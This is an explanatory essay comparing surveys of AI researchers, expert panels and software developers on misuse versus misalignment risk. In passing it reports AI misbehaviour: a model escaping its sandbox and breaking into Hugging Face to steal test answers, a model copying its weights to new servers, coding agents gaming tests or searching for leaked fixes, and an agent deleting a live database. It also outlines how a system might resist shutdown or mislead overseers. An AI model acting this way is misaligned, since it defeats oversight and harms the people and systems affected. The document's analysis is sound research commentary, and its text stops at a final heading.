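# Why technically literate people rank AI misuse above AI misalignment

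## What do misuse and misalignment mean, and who counts as technically literate?

Misuse is harm that people cause by using an artificial intelligence (AI) system for a harmful purpose, such as fraud or a cyberattack. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing goals or behaving in ways that its developers and users did not intend. Many AI safety researchers think misalignment could be catastrophic, because a capable enough system with the wrong goals might escape human control. Other technical people often worry more about misuse. In a large survey of AI researchers, more said their greatest worry was what people will do with AI than what AI might do on its own. Engineers and software developers may well share that ranking, but pollsters have seldom asked them directly.

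The ranking is hard to explain when its terms are loosely defined. Surveys don't always define "misuse" the same way, and some surveys of "experts" combine people who disagree sharply.

### Two causes and two outcomes

The clearest cases of misuse involve criminals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that equals or surpasses people at almost all cognitive tasks.) The paper counts a case as misuse only if the user is acting against the developer's intent. Everyday usage also includes careless or inappropriate use, so people who answer "misuse" in a survey may not have a malicious user in mind.

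A break-in in July 2026 is a good example of misalignment. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on an unreleased model with its guardrails off. The software developer Willison (2026) writes in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that instead of solving the test, the model broke out of its sealed computing environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers. OpenAI attributed the incident to two of its models, and the head of Hugging Face saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to Alspach (2026) in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*. People contributed by setting a hacking test and removing the guardrails, but nobody chose the target or asked for the theft.

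Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An example would be a system that copies itself onto servers its owners cannot reach, so that switching off the original would not stop it. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied to new servers what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). The July 2026 break-in does not meet this definition, because Hugging Face detected it and the two companies began cleaning up.

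Loss of control can have causes other than misalignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes scenarios in which people passively hand over control and others in which someone deliberately releases a highly autonomous system.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. It could come from misalignment, if an AI system disempowered humanity in pursuit of an unintended goal, or from misuse, if a worldwide dictatorship used obedient AI to make itself impossible to remove. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that both dangers are severe and that reducing misalignment can increase the risk of misuse, because a system that reliably does what its user wants will do it for a malicious user too. The paper concludes that many current alignment techniques plausibly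 raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

Misuse and misalignment are causes, and either could lead to outcomes such as loss of control or existential catastrophe. A survey option like "human extinction" therefore doesn't measure concern about misalignment specifically.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019 it was common to divide the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, accepted this division. They define misuse as unethical use, most clearly use with malicious motives, and an accident as harm from a system that behaves in an unintended way, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. They said the division left out structure, meaning the incentives and pressures that make harm likely even when nobody is malicious and nothing malfunctions. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First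 World War, whose interlocking timetables, on one reading, pushed governments towards fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation.

Misuse, accidents and structural risks can be told apart by asking which change would have prevented the harm. Thinking about misuse directs attention to a malicious person's motives or access, and thinking about accidents to an engineer's competence or caution. Where the cause is structural, changing any one person's behaviour would barely change the risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use Uber's fatal self-driving crash of 2018 to show how the categories overlap. The car detected the victim in time, although the crash at first looked like a failure of machine vision. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, at a time when they felt pressed to impress a new chief executive.

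Misalignment counts as an accident in this scheme because it is unintended behaviour, but it fits poorly with errors such as a car misreading the road. Shah, Irpan and colleagues therefore separate mistakes from misalignment. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing that it will, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. They use "knowingly" in a very broad sense. They add that real cases will often combine categories. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a human criminal to help smuggle out its weights.

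Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), objected that the word "accident" absolves developers of a danger they could foresee. Rohin Shah replied that the Boeing 737 MAX crashes count as accidents, yet people still blame Boeing for them. Rob Bensinger thought the main problem was that "accident" sounds minor. Steven Byrnes reported that when he describes an AI that kills everyone against its makers' wishes, newcomers keep hearing a story about somebody using AI to kill everyone on purpose, even after many corrections. This is one person's experience, but if it is at all typical, some of the concern that surveys record as fear of misuse began as a misunderstanding of misalignment.

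### How a system comes by a goal nobody gave it

Programmers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They set up a score, let the system try things, and adjust its internal numbers in whatever direction raises the score. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward for actions in some environment. Training produces behaviour that scored well, and several quite different goals may fit that behaviour equally well.

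*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing worth points. In training, the coin was always at the far right, and the agent became good at the game. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles as well as before.

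The score correctly rewarded only reaching the coin. But in every training level, the same run both reached the coin and went right, so the score could not distinguish between the two goals, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The goals require different behaviour only when the coin is moved. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This fix was easy because the researchers knew which two goals to separate. In a complicated environment, many goals coincide with the intended one, and a developer may not know which of them the system has learned.

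"Goal" here describes behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count a system as having a goal if its behaviour can be viewed as competently performing some task, whether or not it has an inner desire. They also explain why pursuing the wrong goal is worse than an ordinary breakdown. One of their agents had learned to follow an expert guide through a course. When they swapped in a guide that took the wrong route, the agent followed it and piled up penalties, while an agent that moved at random would have scored around zero. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a system with a biased idea of what to aim for can do more damage as its planning improves.

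Sometimes the score itself is faulty, and software people will recognise the result. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) used programming problems in which one expected value in the test file is wrong, so every correct program fails a test. An AI agent can write correct code and fail, report the bad test, or write code that simply returns the wrong answer the test expects. If passing the tests earns the reward, the dishonest program gets it. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that nearly every leading coding model in the study tried to find the existing answer when given hard problems, for instance by searching the project's history for the official fix. Gui attributes this to a shortcut learned in training environments where the answer had leaked, rather than to intelligence. The break-in at Hugging Face was also an attempt to obtain a test's answers.

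### Why different goals can lead to the same sub-goals

Running past a coin is harmless, so the argument that misalignment could be dangerous also relies on instrumental convergence. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, because those sub-goals help achieve almost any goal.

For most goals, whether making money or proving theorems, a system will achieve less if somebody turns it off halfway. A system that can plan will therefore tend to favor plans that keep it switched on. The same reasoning applies to acquiring resources or misleading an overseer who would otherwise step in. This does not require a programmed survival instinct, fear or a wish to live. Langosco and colleagues warn that a highly advanced system with a wrong goal might prevent its operators from shutting it down.

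The argument assumes a much more capable system than the CoinRun agent, which has no notion of an off switch. The system would have to represent its own situation, plan over long periods, and have enough access to the world for its plans to have an effect. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, though those abilities were improving. They also report that experts disagree widely about whether loss of control will ever happen.

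### Where military AI falls

Military AI, which comes up in survey answers, is hard to classify as either misuse or misalignment. If misuse means unethical use, then whether a lawful military use counts depends on one's view of the war or the weapon. Critics may call it misuse even when the developer has signed a contract for that use. Under Shah, Irpan and colleagues' definition, the contracted use is not misuse, because the developer agreed to it. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of AI researchers in which the category "malicious use" covers intentional harm by "members of the public or criminals", yet the sample answer for that category names armed forces.

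A targeting system can also fail. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) lists weapons platforms among the critical systems that fragile machine learning could cripple. Structural pressures can also influence whether states adopt autonomous weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote former deputy defence secretary Bob Work, who thought the US would adopt them only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by operating "at machine speed".

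Suppose an army lawfully uses software to pick targets, and the software marks a bus as a troop carrier. Someone who opposes the war will call the whole deployment misuse. An engineer will look for the fault in the classifier, while a strategist may blame the pace of the fighting, which left officers only a few seconds to check the target. A respondent who writes "military AI" on a survey could mean any of these problems.

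### Whom the surveys ask

A technically literate non-specialist is someone trained in engineering, software or a similar field who does not work on AI safety. Surveys rarely sample that group as such. They reach neighbouring or overlapping ones:

- AI safety researchers, whose main work is preventing harm from advanced AI, including misalignment.
- AI researchers, who publish or work in AI or machine learning, whether or not on safety. They are easy to find through the author lists of conferences, so much of the evidence is about them.
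- Software developers, who write programs and may use AI every day without ever having trained a model.
- Other engineers, in civil, mechanical or electrical work for example, who know a lot about how machines fail and may know little about machine learning.
- Security officials, in government or in companies, who spend their working lives on hostile people. Not all of them have technical training.
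- The general public.

Mixing these groups can hide a large disagreement. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 "AI experts", of whom about 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. The whole sample averaged 3.13, close to neutral, but safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and the industry group 3.57. The gap is wide, but the exact figures deserve little weight because about one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, and the safety researchers were only a handful, most of them from a single fellowship programme. The industry group worked in AI or related fields, so they are a poor stand-in for a bridge engineer or a web developer.

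*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that AGI was almost absent from them. Studies that leave out very advanced AI can't show much about how people weigh misalignment.

### Three ways of asking

Surveys can ask people to name their top worry, rate their concern or their agreement with a statement, or estimate a probability, so the answers can look contradictory when they are not. Karanam describes a survey in which researchers at University College London asked AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?" About 3% of the 3,718 answers were about existential risk. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field also cites the AI Impacts survey of conference authors, in which roughly 40% gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from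 AI progress.

These were different samples, and "catastrophic" is broader than "existential", but the same person could have given all three answers. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe has a 10% chance and large-scale fraud is certain may well write "fraud" when they can name only one worry, and still agree that researchers should take catastrophe seriously.

Asking people to name their top worry produces a ranking, but that ranking partly reflects how readily each risk comes to mind. If people rate each risk separately, they can say they are very concerned about all of them. Probability estimates leave out how bad the outcome would be, and asking how likely misuse is yields almost no information because criminals already use AI for scams. To show that someone ranks misuse above misalignment, a survey would have to define both and ask the same person about each on the same scale, with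 separate questions for likelihood and severity.

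## What do AI researchers say worries them most?

AI researchers name misuse as their greatest worry at least twice as often as misalignment. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the University College London survey, which asked researchers for the "one thing" that worried them most. Roughly a fifth of the answers concerned misuse, loosely defined, and at most about 8% concerned misalignment or its possible consequences.

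Misalignment looks like a more serious concern in two other large surveys, though it doesn't come first in either. Much of the difference comes from the form of the question, and some from who answered.

### The University College London survey

O'Donovan's team started from 43,325 papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language processing posted to a preprint repository between January 2020 and February 2024. In June and July 2024 the team emailed 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors, chosen at random. Of these, 7,595 started the survey, which gives the published response rate of 7.6%, and 5,318 finished it. The analysis uses 4,260 responses, or about 4% of the people invited, and 3,718 of those respondents wrote an answer to the question about their greatest worry.

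Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, 71% had a doctorate, and 75% said their job mostly involved AI. The sample also includes people from other fields of science and engineering who use AI tools in their own work. They are the survey's closest match to technically literate non-specialists, but the paper doesn't report their results separately, so its findings are about AI researchers.

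With so few replies, the people who answered may differ from those who didn't, and O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection. A survey from a department of science and technology studies may have appealed most to researchers who already think about AI's social effects, which would push answers towards jobs, bias and misuse. It could also have attracted people with strong fears about advanced AI, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

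The team sorted the answers by hand after topic-modelling software proved unhelpful. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories, which the team refined to 51. The team then assigned each answer up to three categories. Malicious use came first, at 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and the impact on jobs at 7.1%. Alignment and control came up in 4.0% of answers. Existential risk ranked sixteenth, at 3.4%, and disempowerment came up in 1.0%.

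The published percentages add up to about 137%, so the average answer received about 1.4 codes, even though the question asked for one thing. The "misuse" code also covers careless use, since it is described as "incorrect or inappropriate use of AI". That would include a hospital relying on a diagnostic tool for kinds of patients it was never tested on. Yet the sample answer beside the description is about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds malicious. Karanam, who did most of the coding, says that few of the respondents who worried about misuse described a specific case, leaving it unclear whom they had in mind or whether the harm was intended. The 9.9% therefore combines fears of malicious and careless use in unknown proportions.

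### Adding up the codes

The ranking depends heavily on which codes are grouped as one worry. The totals below are sums of the published shares, so they are too high wherever one answer received two of the grouped codes.

| Grouping | Codes included | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse only | malicious use; fraud | 11.5% |
| Misuse, loosely defined | malicious use; misuse | 20.5% |
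| All worries about how people use AI | malicious use; misuse; overuse; uncritical use | 26.8% |
| Existential risk only | existential risk | 3.4% |
| Misalignment and its possible results | alignment and control; existential risk; disempowerment | 8.4% |
| The same, counted generously | the three above; advanced AI; unspecified safety fears | 12.0% |
| Corporate power and unequal gains | power concentration; inequality; profit-driven development; tech companies | 13.0% |

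Double counting matters little for misuse. O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of the four worries about use, while the four percentages add up to 26.8%, so the overlap among them is only about two percentage points. The overlap between malicious use and misuse can't be larger than that, so these two codes together cover at least about 18% of answers. There is no such combined figure for the three misalignment codes, which would cover 8.4% of answers if they never overlapped and only 4.0% if they overlapped completely. Misuse therefore leads misalignment by somewhere between two to one and five to one.

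Even 8.4% is a generous estimate of the share of people worried about misalignment. The existential risk code covers fear of catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, which misuse could cause. Disempowerment here includes losing a sense of meaning because of automation, which could happen even if AI systems did exactly what people intended.

Where misalignment ranks among researchers' worries depends on how the survey's codes are grouped, so people can choose a grouping that makes researchers seem more or less worried about AI catastrophe. With the codes left as they are, existential risk misses the top ten, as Karanam reports. Merging the three misalignment codes and leaving every other code alone moves misalignment up to as high as fourth, just behind misinformation and ahead of jobs. Adding the vague answers about advanced AI and safety brings the total to 12.0%, which is larger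 than malicious use, the survey's top code. But this comparison is unfair, because it combines the misalignment codes while keeping the misuse codes separate. It also includes an answer coded "advanced AI" that merely calls AGI "the most interesting one", which is hardly a worry.

Merging the related codes for both misuse and misalignment puts misuse back on top by a wide margin. Worries about corporate power and unequal gains are split across four codes, so the top four entries on the original list don't show how common these worries are. Together they reach as much as 13.0%, more than the generous count for misalignment.

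None of the 51 codes is for weapons or military use. The closest is geopolitics, at 0.2%, which covers international competition and conflict. An answer about autonomous weapons would presumably have been coded as malicious use, as was the one that named armed forces, but the published codes don't show how much of the 10.6% for malicious use is about war. The researchers do seem to have views on military AI, since they were much less enthusiastic about government funding for it than for AI in healthcare or education.

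The respondent who mentioned armed forces is also one of the few whose published answer explicitly compares misuse with misalignment. This person worried about people using much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit, not about a superintelligent AI that had "gone-rogue". Most answers contain no comparison, so the survey results don't show whether a researcher who wrote "misuse" considers misalignment absurd or ranks it a close second.

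### Belief in AGI explains only part of it

The figure may be low because many researchers don't expect AI to become powerful enough for misalignment to matter much, and the survey gives this explanation some support. In the survey, 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable gave a worry about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Those who didn't think it inevitable were more likely to worry about hype (10% against 2%).

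Even among researchers who think AGI is coming, about 95% named some other worry, so disbelief in AGI can't be the main reason misalignment ranks low. The statement about AGI gave no date or definition, so someone who expects AGI in 2090 could agree with it while worrying about this year's scams. Working in industry made no difference either, since Karanam reports that about 3% of both academics and industry researchers named existential risk.

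A researcher's top worry also isn't necessarily a strong one, since many researchers like AI overall. In the same survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater.

### The same people, given a list

The researchers also answered a multiple-choice question about how AI could have a negative impact on people's lives. Their top three answers were disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime. The options came from a survey of the British public, and the public chose the same three.

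Few free-text answers raised privacy (4.0%), security (1.2%), training data (1.1%) or fraud (0.9%). The malicious use code must include some fear of cybercrime, but privacy has its own code and still came in level with alignment. The likely explanation is that people can easily agree that a listed harm is real without having thought of it themselves.

A list of risks can remind people of some they would have forgotten, but whoever writes it decides which risks they can choose. An open question avoids that, but its results partly reflect *salience*, or how readily a risk comes to mind. In 2024 any AI researcher could think of a deepfake or a phishing email from that week's news. An example of dangerous misalignment would have taken more effort, since the break-in at Hugging Face was still two years away.

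### Probabilities and levels of concern

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for AI Impacts and published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They recruited people who had published at major AI conferences and in journals, so their sample is similar in kind to the one from University College London.

One part of the survey presented eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The share of respondents who answered "substantial" or "extreme" was highest for these five:

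1. AI makes it easy to spread false information, for instance through deepfakes (86%).
2. AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion (79%).
3. AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%).
4. Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations (73%).
5. AI worsens economic inequality by benefiting some people disproportionately (71%).

The other six ranked lower. Two describe misalignment. In one, a powerful system whose goals were set incorrectly causes a catastrophe. In the other, systems with the wrong goals become powerful and reduce humans' role in making decisions. The remaining four were about biased systems making injustice worse, automation leaving most people economically powerless, automation making it hard to find meaning, and people spending less time with one another. Even so, for each of the eleven, more than 30% of respondents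 thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

Misuse ranks higher here too. The first, third and fourth scenarios are mostly about what people do with AI. The second is ambiguous, because an "AI system" that manipulates public opinion could be a propagandist's tool or acting on its own. But the gap looks much smaller than in London. Nearly a third or more of researchers consider a misalignment scenario worth substantial concern, whereas only 4.0% of the answers in London were about alignment and control. The ratings let researchers express several serious worries at once, which the London question did not.

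Grace and colleagues also asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median answer was 5%, so half of those who replied gave at least that. This figure seems the hardest to reconcile with the 3.4% who named existential risk in London.

A hypothetical researcher shows how both can be true. She studies image generation and is almost certain that faked videos will distort elections in the next few years. She also puts the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5%, the median answer, with most of that risk coming after 2040. Asked what worries her most, she writes "fake news", which is coded as misinformation and not as existential risk. Asked to rate scenarios, she marks false information "extreme" and badly set goals "substantial". Her answers are consistent, but if everyone surveyed were like her,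 the results could support one headline that no AI researcher is most worried about extinction and another that the typical AI researcher sees a 5% chance of it.

People don't usually calculate expected deaths before saying what worries them. A researcher who ranks misuse above misalignment might still be asked to defend that order if worry should follow the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and few election scandals could be expected to cause nearly as many.

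### The dispute over asking for a probability

O'Donovan and colleagues think the AI Impacts survey's framing undermines its value. They note that an organisation focused on existential risk ran it. They mainly object that it treated researchers as experts with privileged access to the future and asked them to put numbers on it. In their view, this reveals very little about how diverse or uncertain researchers' opinions are, and doesn't let people describe the risks differently. They intended their own open question to allow this.

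Grace answered questions about the method in a 2024 FAQ, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite as an interesting response on the choices behind both surveys. She and her co-authors also concede part of the objection in their original paper. They warn that forecasting is difficult, that subject experts have often done it poorly, and that they know of no special forecasting skill among their respondents. They tried to limit self-selection by saying little about the survey's content in the invitations.

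They also gave different respondents different wordings of the extinction question, and the results support some of the critics' suspicion. One version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances in general, and its median answer was 5%. Another asked only about cases caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. The second is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable, yet its median answer was 10%. Different people answered each version, so chance could explain some of the gap, but a more vivid story about machines out of control may well have made the outcome seem more likely. This is a reason to doubt that the 5% figure measures the risk.

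The objection is weaker when the survey is used to learn what researchers believe. Someone who writes 5% is evidently not dismissing the possibility, even if the figure is a poor forecast. And the complaint about a single framing does not apply to the eleven scenarios, most of which are unrelated to extinction and none of which required probabilities.

The survey's open question showed that few researchers put existential risk first, but it did not measure how concerned they were about it. The survey therefore can't support what Karanam's title suggests, that AI researchers are not concerned about the existential threat of AI. By the same reasoning, researchers would not be concerned about unemployment, because only 7.1% named jobs.

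### A panel of risk specialists

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts who were much closer to the subject. Each had at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions on AI governance and risk. The panel included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers, and only nine members reported working for a frontier AI company. Expertise in misalignment was claimed by 125 members, and expertise in weapons and cyberattacks by 84. If familiarity with the subject were enough to make people rank misalignment first, this panel should have come close to doing so.

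The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, each expert sees the spread of everyone's ratings and the anonymous reasons behind them, and can then revise their own ratings. The researchers ran three rounds from September to November 2025, and 79% of the panel completed all of them.

From a list of 24 risks, each expert picked up to three that most concerned them for the next five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Loss of consensus reality, where people no longer share a common picture of the facts, and dangerous capabilities were each chosen by 21.6%. Misalignment was outside the top five, so at most 21.6% of the panel chose it.

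Weapons and cyberattacks led by a small margin. If the experts had each picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of them. About twice that share chose weapons and cyberattacks, and nearly three quarters did not. Saeri and colleagues describe the result as dispersion rather than consensus.

The top category combines malware with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and with lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision for each attack. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham reports that Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, explained the category's high rating mainly in terms of software, because modern infrastructure runs on code, and coding and hacking are among the areas where AI is improving fastest. An expert who chose the category could therefore have been thinking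 of an attack on a power station's control system rather than of military weapons such as drones.

### Why the panel's worries differed from its severity ratings

The same panel also estimated how bad each risk could get by 2030. Here experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, 100 billion dollars in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy.

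The risks with the highest average severity across the five levels were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (the race between companies or states), and weapons and cyberattacks, all at 3.49 out of 5. Power centralisation followed at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. These scores are so close that the order means little. Misalignment was again outside the top five.

Misalignment, however, ranks higher on probability of catastrophe than on average severity. Experts put that probability at 9% with pragmatic mitigations, meaning cost-effective efforts by companies and governments. This was a fall of eight percentage points, which implies about 17% without them. That is below dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%), and about level with competitive dynamics (16.6%). False information ranked above misalignment on average severity but had only a 12.8% chance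 of catastrophe.

A risk can have a higher average severity than another but a lower chance of catastrophe if experts are almost certain it will do fairly serious harm. Suppose an expert divides 100 points among five levels of harm, scored from 5 for catastrophic to 1 for negligible. For false information, the expert gives 13 points to catastrophic harm, 35 to severe, 38 to substantial, 11 to minor and 3 to negligible, so the average is 3.44. For misalignment, which the expert thinks could be terrible or come to very little, the points are 17, 25, 28, 20 and 10, so the average is 3.19. (The points and the 3.19 are invented, but the 3.44 is not.) This expert would rank false information higher by average severity and misalignment higher by chance of catastrophe.

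The panel's top-three picks diverged from both measures. Overreliance on AI came eighth among the concerns and twentieth in severity. One reason may be that the entire panel voted on top concerns, while each risk's severity was rated by 34 to 163 experts who claimed expertise in it. An expert on privacy would have voted on bioweapons and misalignment without having rated either. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside the experts' own fields may have drawn votes because they were salient. They also allow that experts may have cared about things the severity scale left out. A harm that seems certain and hard to reverse, such as students ceasing to think for themselves, could reasonably trouble someone more than its severity score suggests.

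As in London, the results depend on how the categories are defined. A misaligned system that hacks a bank could fall under misalignment or dangerous capabilities. The study put harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a human to wield AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could equally come from misuse, misalignment or accident. So an unknown part of the 21.6% for dangerous capabilities reflects concern about misalignment. Adding that share to the one for misalignment could count some experts twice, because an expert could pick both.

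Misalignment may also have lost votes because of its label, since an engineer could reject the wording and still worry a great deal about the failures it is meant to cover. MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists the risk as "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Some panel members objected that AI has no goals of its own. Another replied with the example of a coding agent that deletes part of a company's live database while carrying out a checklist it wrote for itself. That expert was willing to call this pursuing a goal, and asked readers to imagine the same mistake in an aviation authority's passenger records.

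The probabilities should be read with caution. The panel gave all 24 risks, including toxic content, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. People who must divide 100 points among five boxes may be reluctant to leave the last one empty. Specialists who volunteer for a study of AI risk are also likely to be more worried than most, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. A loss of 100 billion dollars is enough to count as a catastrophe, so the 17% for misalignment can't be compared with the 5% for extinction in the AI Impacts survey.

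### How far ahead people are looking

The Delphi panel looked five years ahead, the AI Impacts scenarios covered thirty years, and the London researchers set no period. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) explains that five years was short enough for grounded judgements but long enough to include emerging risks. The team had considered ten to fifteen years but expected that to add much more uncertainty for little practical gain.

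Asking about a short period makes misalignment in particular look less serious. Criminals already use AI for fraud and hacking, so those risks look serious over any period. Dangerous misalignment requires systems that can plan well and act with little supervision. Someone who expects such systems in the late 2030s would rate the danger before 2030 as near zero but could still consider it the greatest risk of the century. This person would answer the five-year question in much the same way as someone who thinks misalignment is science fiction.

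Rapid progress can change researchers' answers even if their theories of AI risk stay the same. One Delphi expert expected the next five years to bring many narrow AI agents, each optimizing for something like profit or user engagement, and therefore many small misalignments instead of one superintelligence. Another expected that by 2030 the best models would reliably finish software tasks that take a human engineer 40 to 80 hours, and thought that would be enough for a misaligned system to mount a sustained cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Both experts accept that misalignment is real, but they disagree about how capable AI will be in five years.

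## What do developers, engineers and security officials rank first?

There is much less evidence about technical people outside AI research. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs one of the largest surveys of software developers. It asked about the dangers of AI in 2018 and about AI ethics in 2024, but neither question included a choice between misuse and misalignment. In a 2026 survey of US national security specialists, misuse was a possible answer and ranked first by a wide margin. However, many of the specialists were officials and policymakers rather than engineers, and 87% of those surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years.

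Most developers worry that the AI tools they work with get things wrong, which is neither misuse nor misalignment.

### Developers and superhuman AI in 2018

Stack Overflow's *The 2018 Developer Survey Results are Live* (2018) reports that more than 100,000 developers took the survey in January 2018. They picked the most dangerous and the most exciting aspect of AI from four options, listed in HackerNoon's *The biggest takeaways from StackOverflow's Developer Survey 2018*. The percentages come from Dice's *Artificial Intelligence Doesn't Scare Developers* and Computer Weekly's *Coders feel responsible for impact of artificial intelligence on society*. Neither article gives figures for fairness, so the fairness row shows the remaining percentage, assuming every developer chose one option.

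| Aspect of AI | Most dangerous | Most exciting |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms making important decisions | 28.6% | 23.5% |
| AI surpassing human intelligence | 28% | 23.3% |
| Changing definitions of fairness in human and algorithmic decisions | about 24% | about 12% |
| Automation of jobs | 19.8% | 40.8% |

The option closest to misalignment, AI surpassing human intelligence, came within a percentage point of first place, which suggests that developers in 2018 didn't dismiss the idea. But the list didn't include misuse. A developer who most feared a criminal using AI to write malware had to pick something else or write that in.

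The two leading answers are also hard to classify as misuse or misalignment. A bank's lending software, which makes important decisions, could harm people through a programming error or by doing exactly what the bank wanted. Someone might fear superhuman AI because it would pursue its own goals, or because it would make its owner too powerful, which is closer to a worry about misuse. The 28% therefore doesn't measure how many developers feared misalignment.

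Developers could also answer in their own words, and Stack Overflow's report, which Computer Weekly quotes, found "not much serious worry about Skynet", the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. This is weak evidence that developers thought misalignment was silly, because anyone who feared superhuman AI could tick that option and had little reason to write about it.

Many of the written answers were about bias built into algorithms and about AI whose decisions nobody can inspect. The second concern is related to misalignment because, as with the CoinRun agent, a system's behaviour in training may not reveal which goal it has learned. Developers who want to see how a system reaches its decisions are asking for a way to identify that goal, whether or not they worry about misalignment.

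Among the developers, 72% were more excited than worried about AI, 19% were more worried, and about 8% hadn't given it much thought. Data scientists and machine learning specialists were the most concerned group. If that is still true, AI researchers are an imperfect guide to how worried other developers are.

When asked who was primarily responsible for considering the consequences of AI, 47.8% of developers chose the people who create it and 27.9% chose a government or other regulator. The other options were industry leaders and nobody. Users weren't an option, so these answers can't show whether developers would blame a harmful outcome on the user or on the system's design.

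### The 79% who named misinformation

In 2024 more than 65,000 developers from 185 countries took part, as Stack Overflow (2024) announced. About half of them, 33,701 people, answered a question about which "AI ethical responsibilities" mattered most to them. They could tick as many as they liked, and Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) gives results for six:

- circulating misinformation (79.4%)
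- missing or incorrect attribution of sources (64.7%)
- biased results (49.6%)
- imitating a person's likeness (37.2%)
- energy demand (36.3%)
- replacing jobs (34.1%)

None of these is misalignment or loss of control. That no developer named either one is a fact about the list.

The 79% doesn't measure concern about misuse either, because a developer who ticked misinformation may have been thinking of a propagandist with a text generator or of a chatbot that recommends a software function that doesn't exist. Stack Overflow's summary refers to misinformation "in AI results", which fits the chatbot case at least as well. The option that most clearly describes misuse, imitating someone's likeness, came fourth.

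The percentages add up to about 301%, so the average respondent selected about three of the six options. The 79% is the share who considered misinformation important, and it can't be compared with the 28% from 2018, when respondents had to choose a single greatest danger. Stack Overflow also has a stake in attribution, the second most selected concern, because AI companies use its members' answers and don't always credit them. Further analysis can't add concerns that the survey left out. *From code to concern* uses the 2024 data to compare the ethical concerns of different demographic groups, but only on the options that Stack Overflow offered.

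### What developers fear from their own tools

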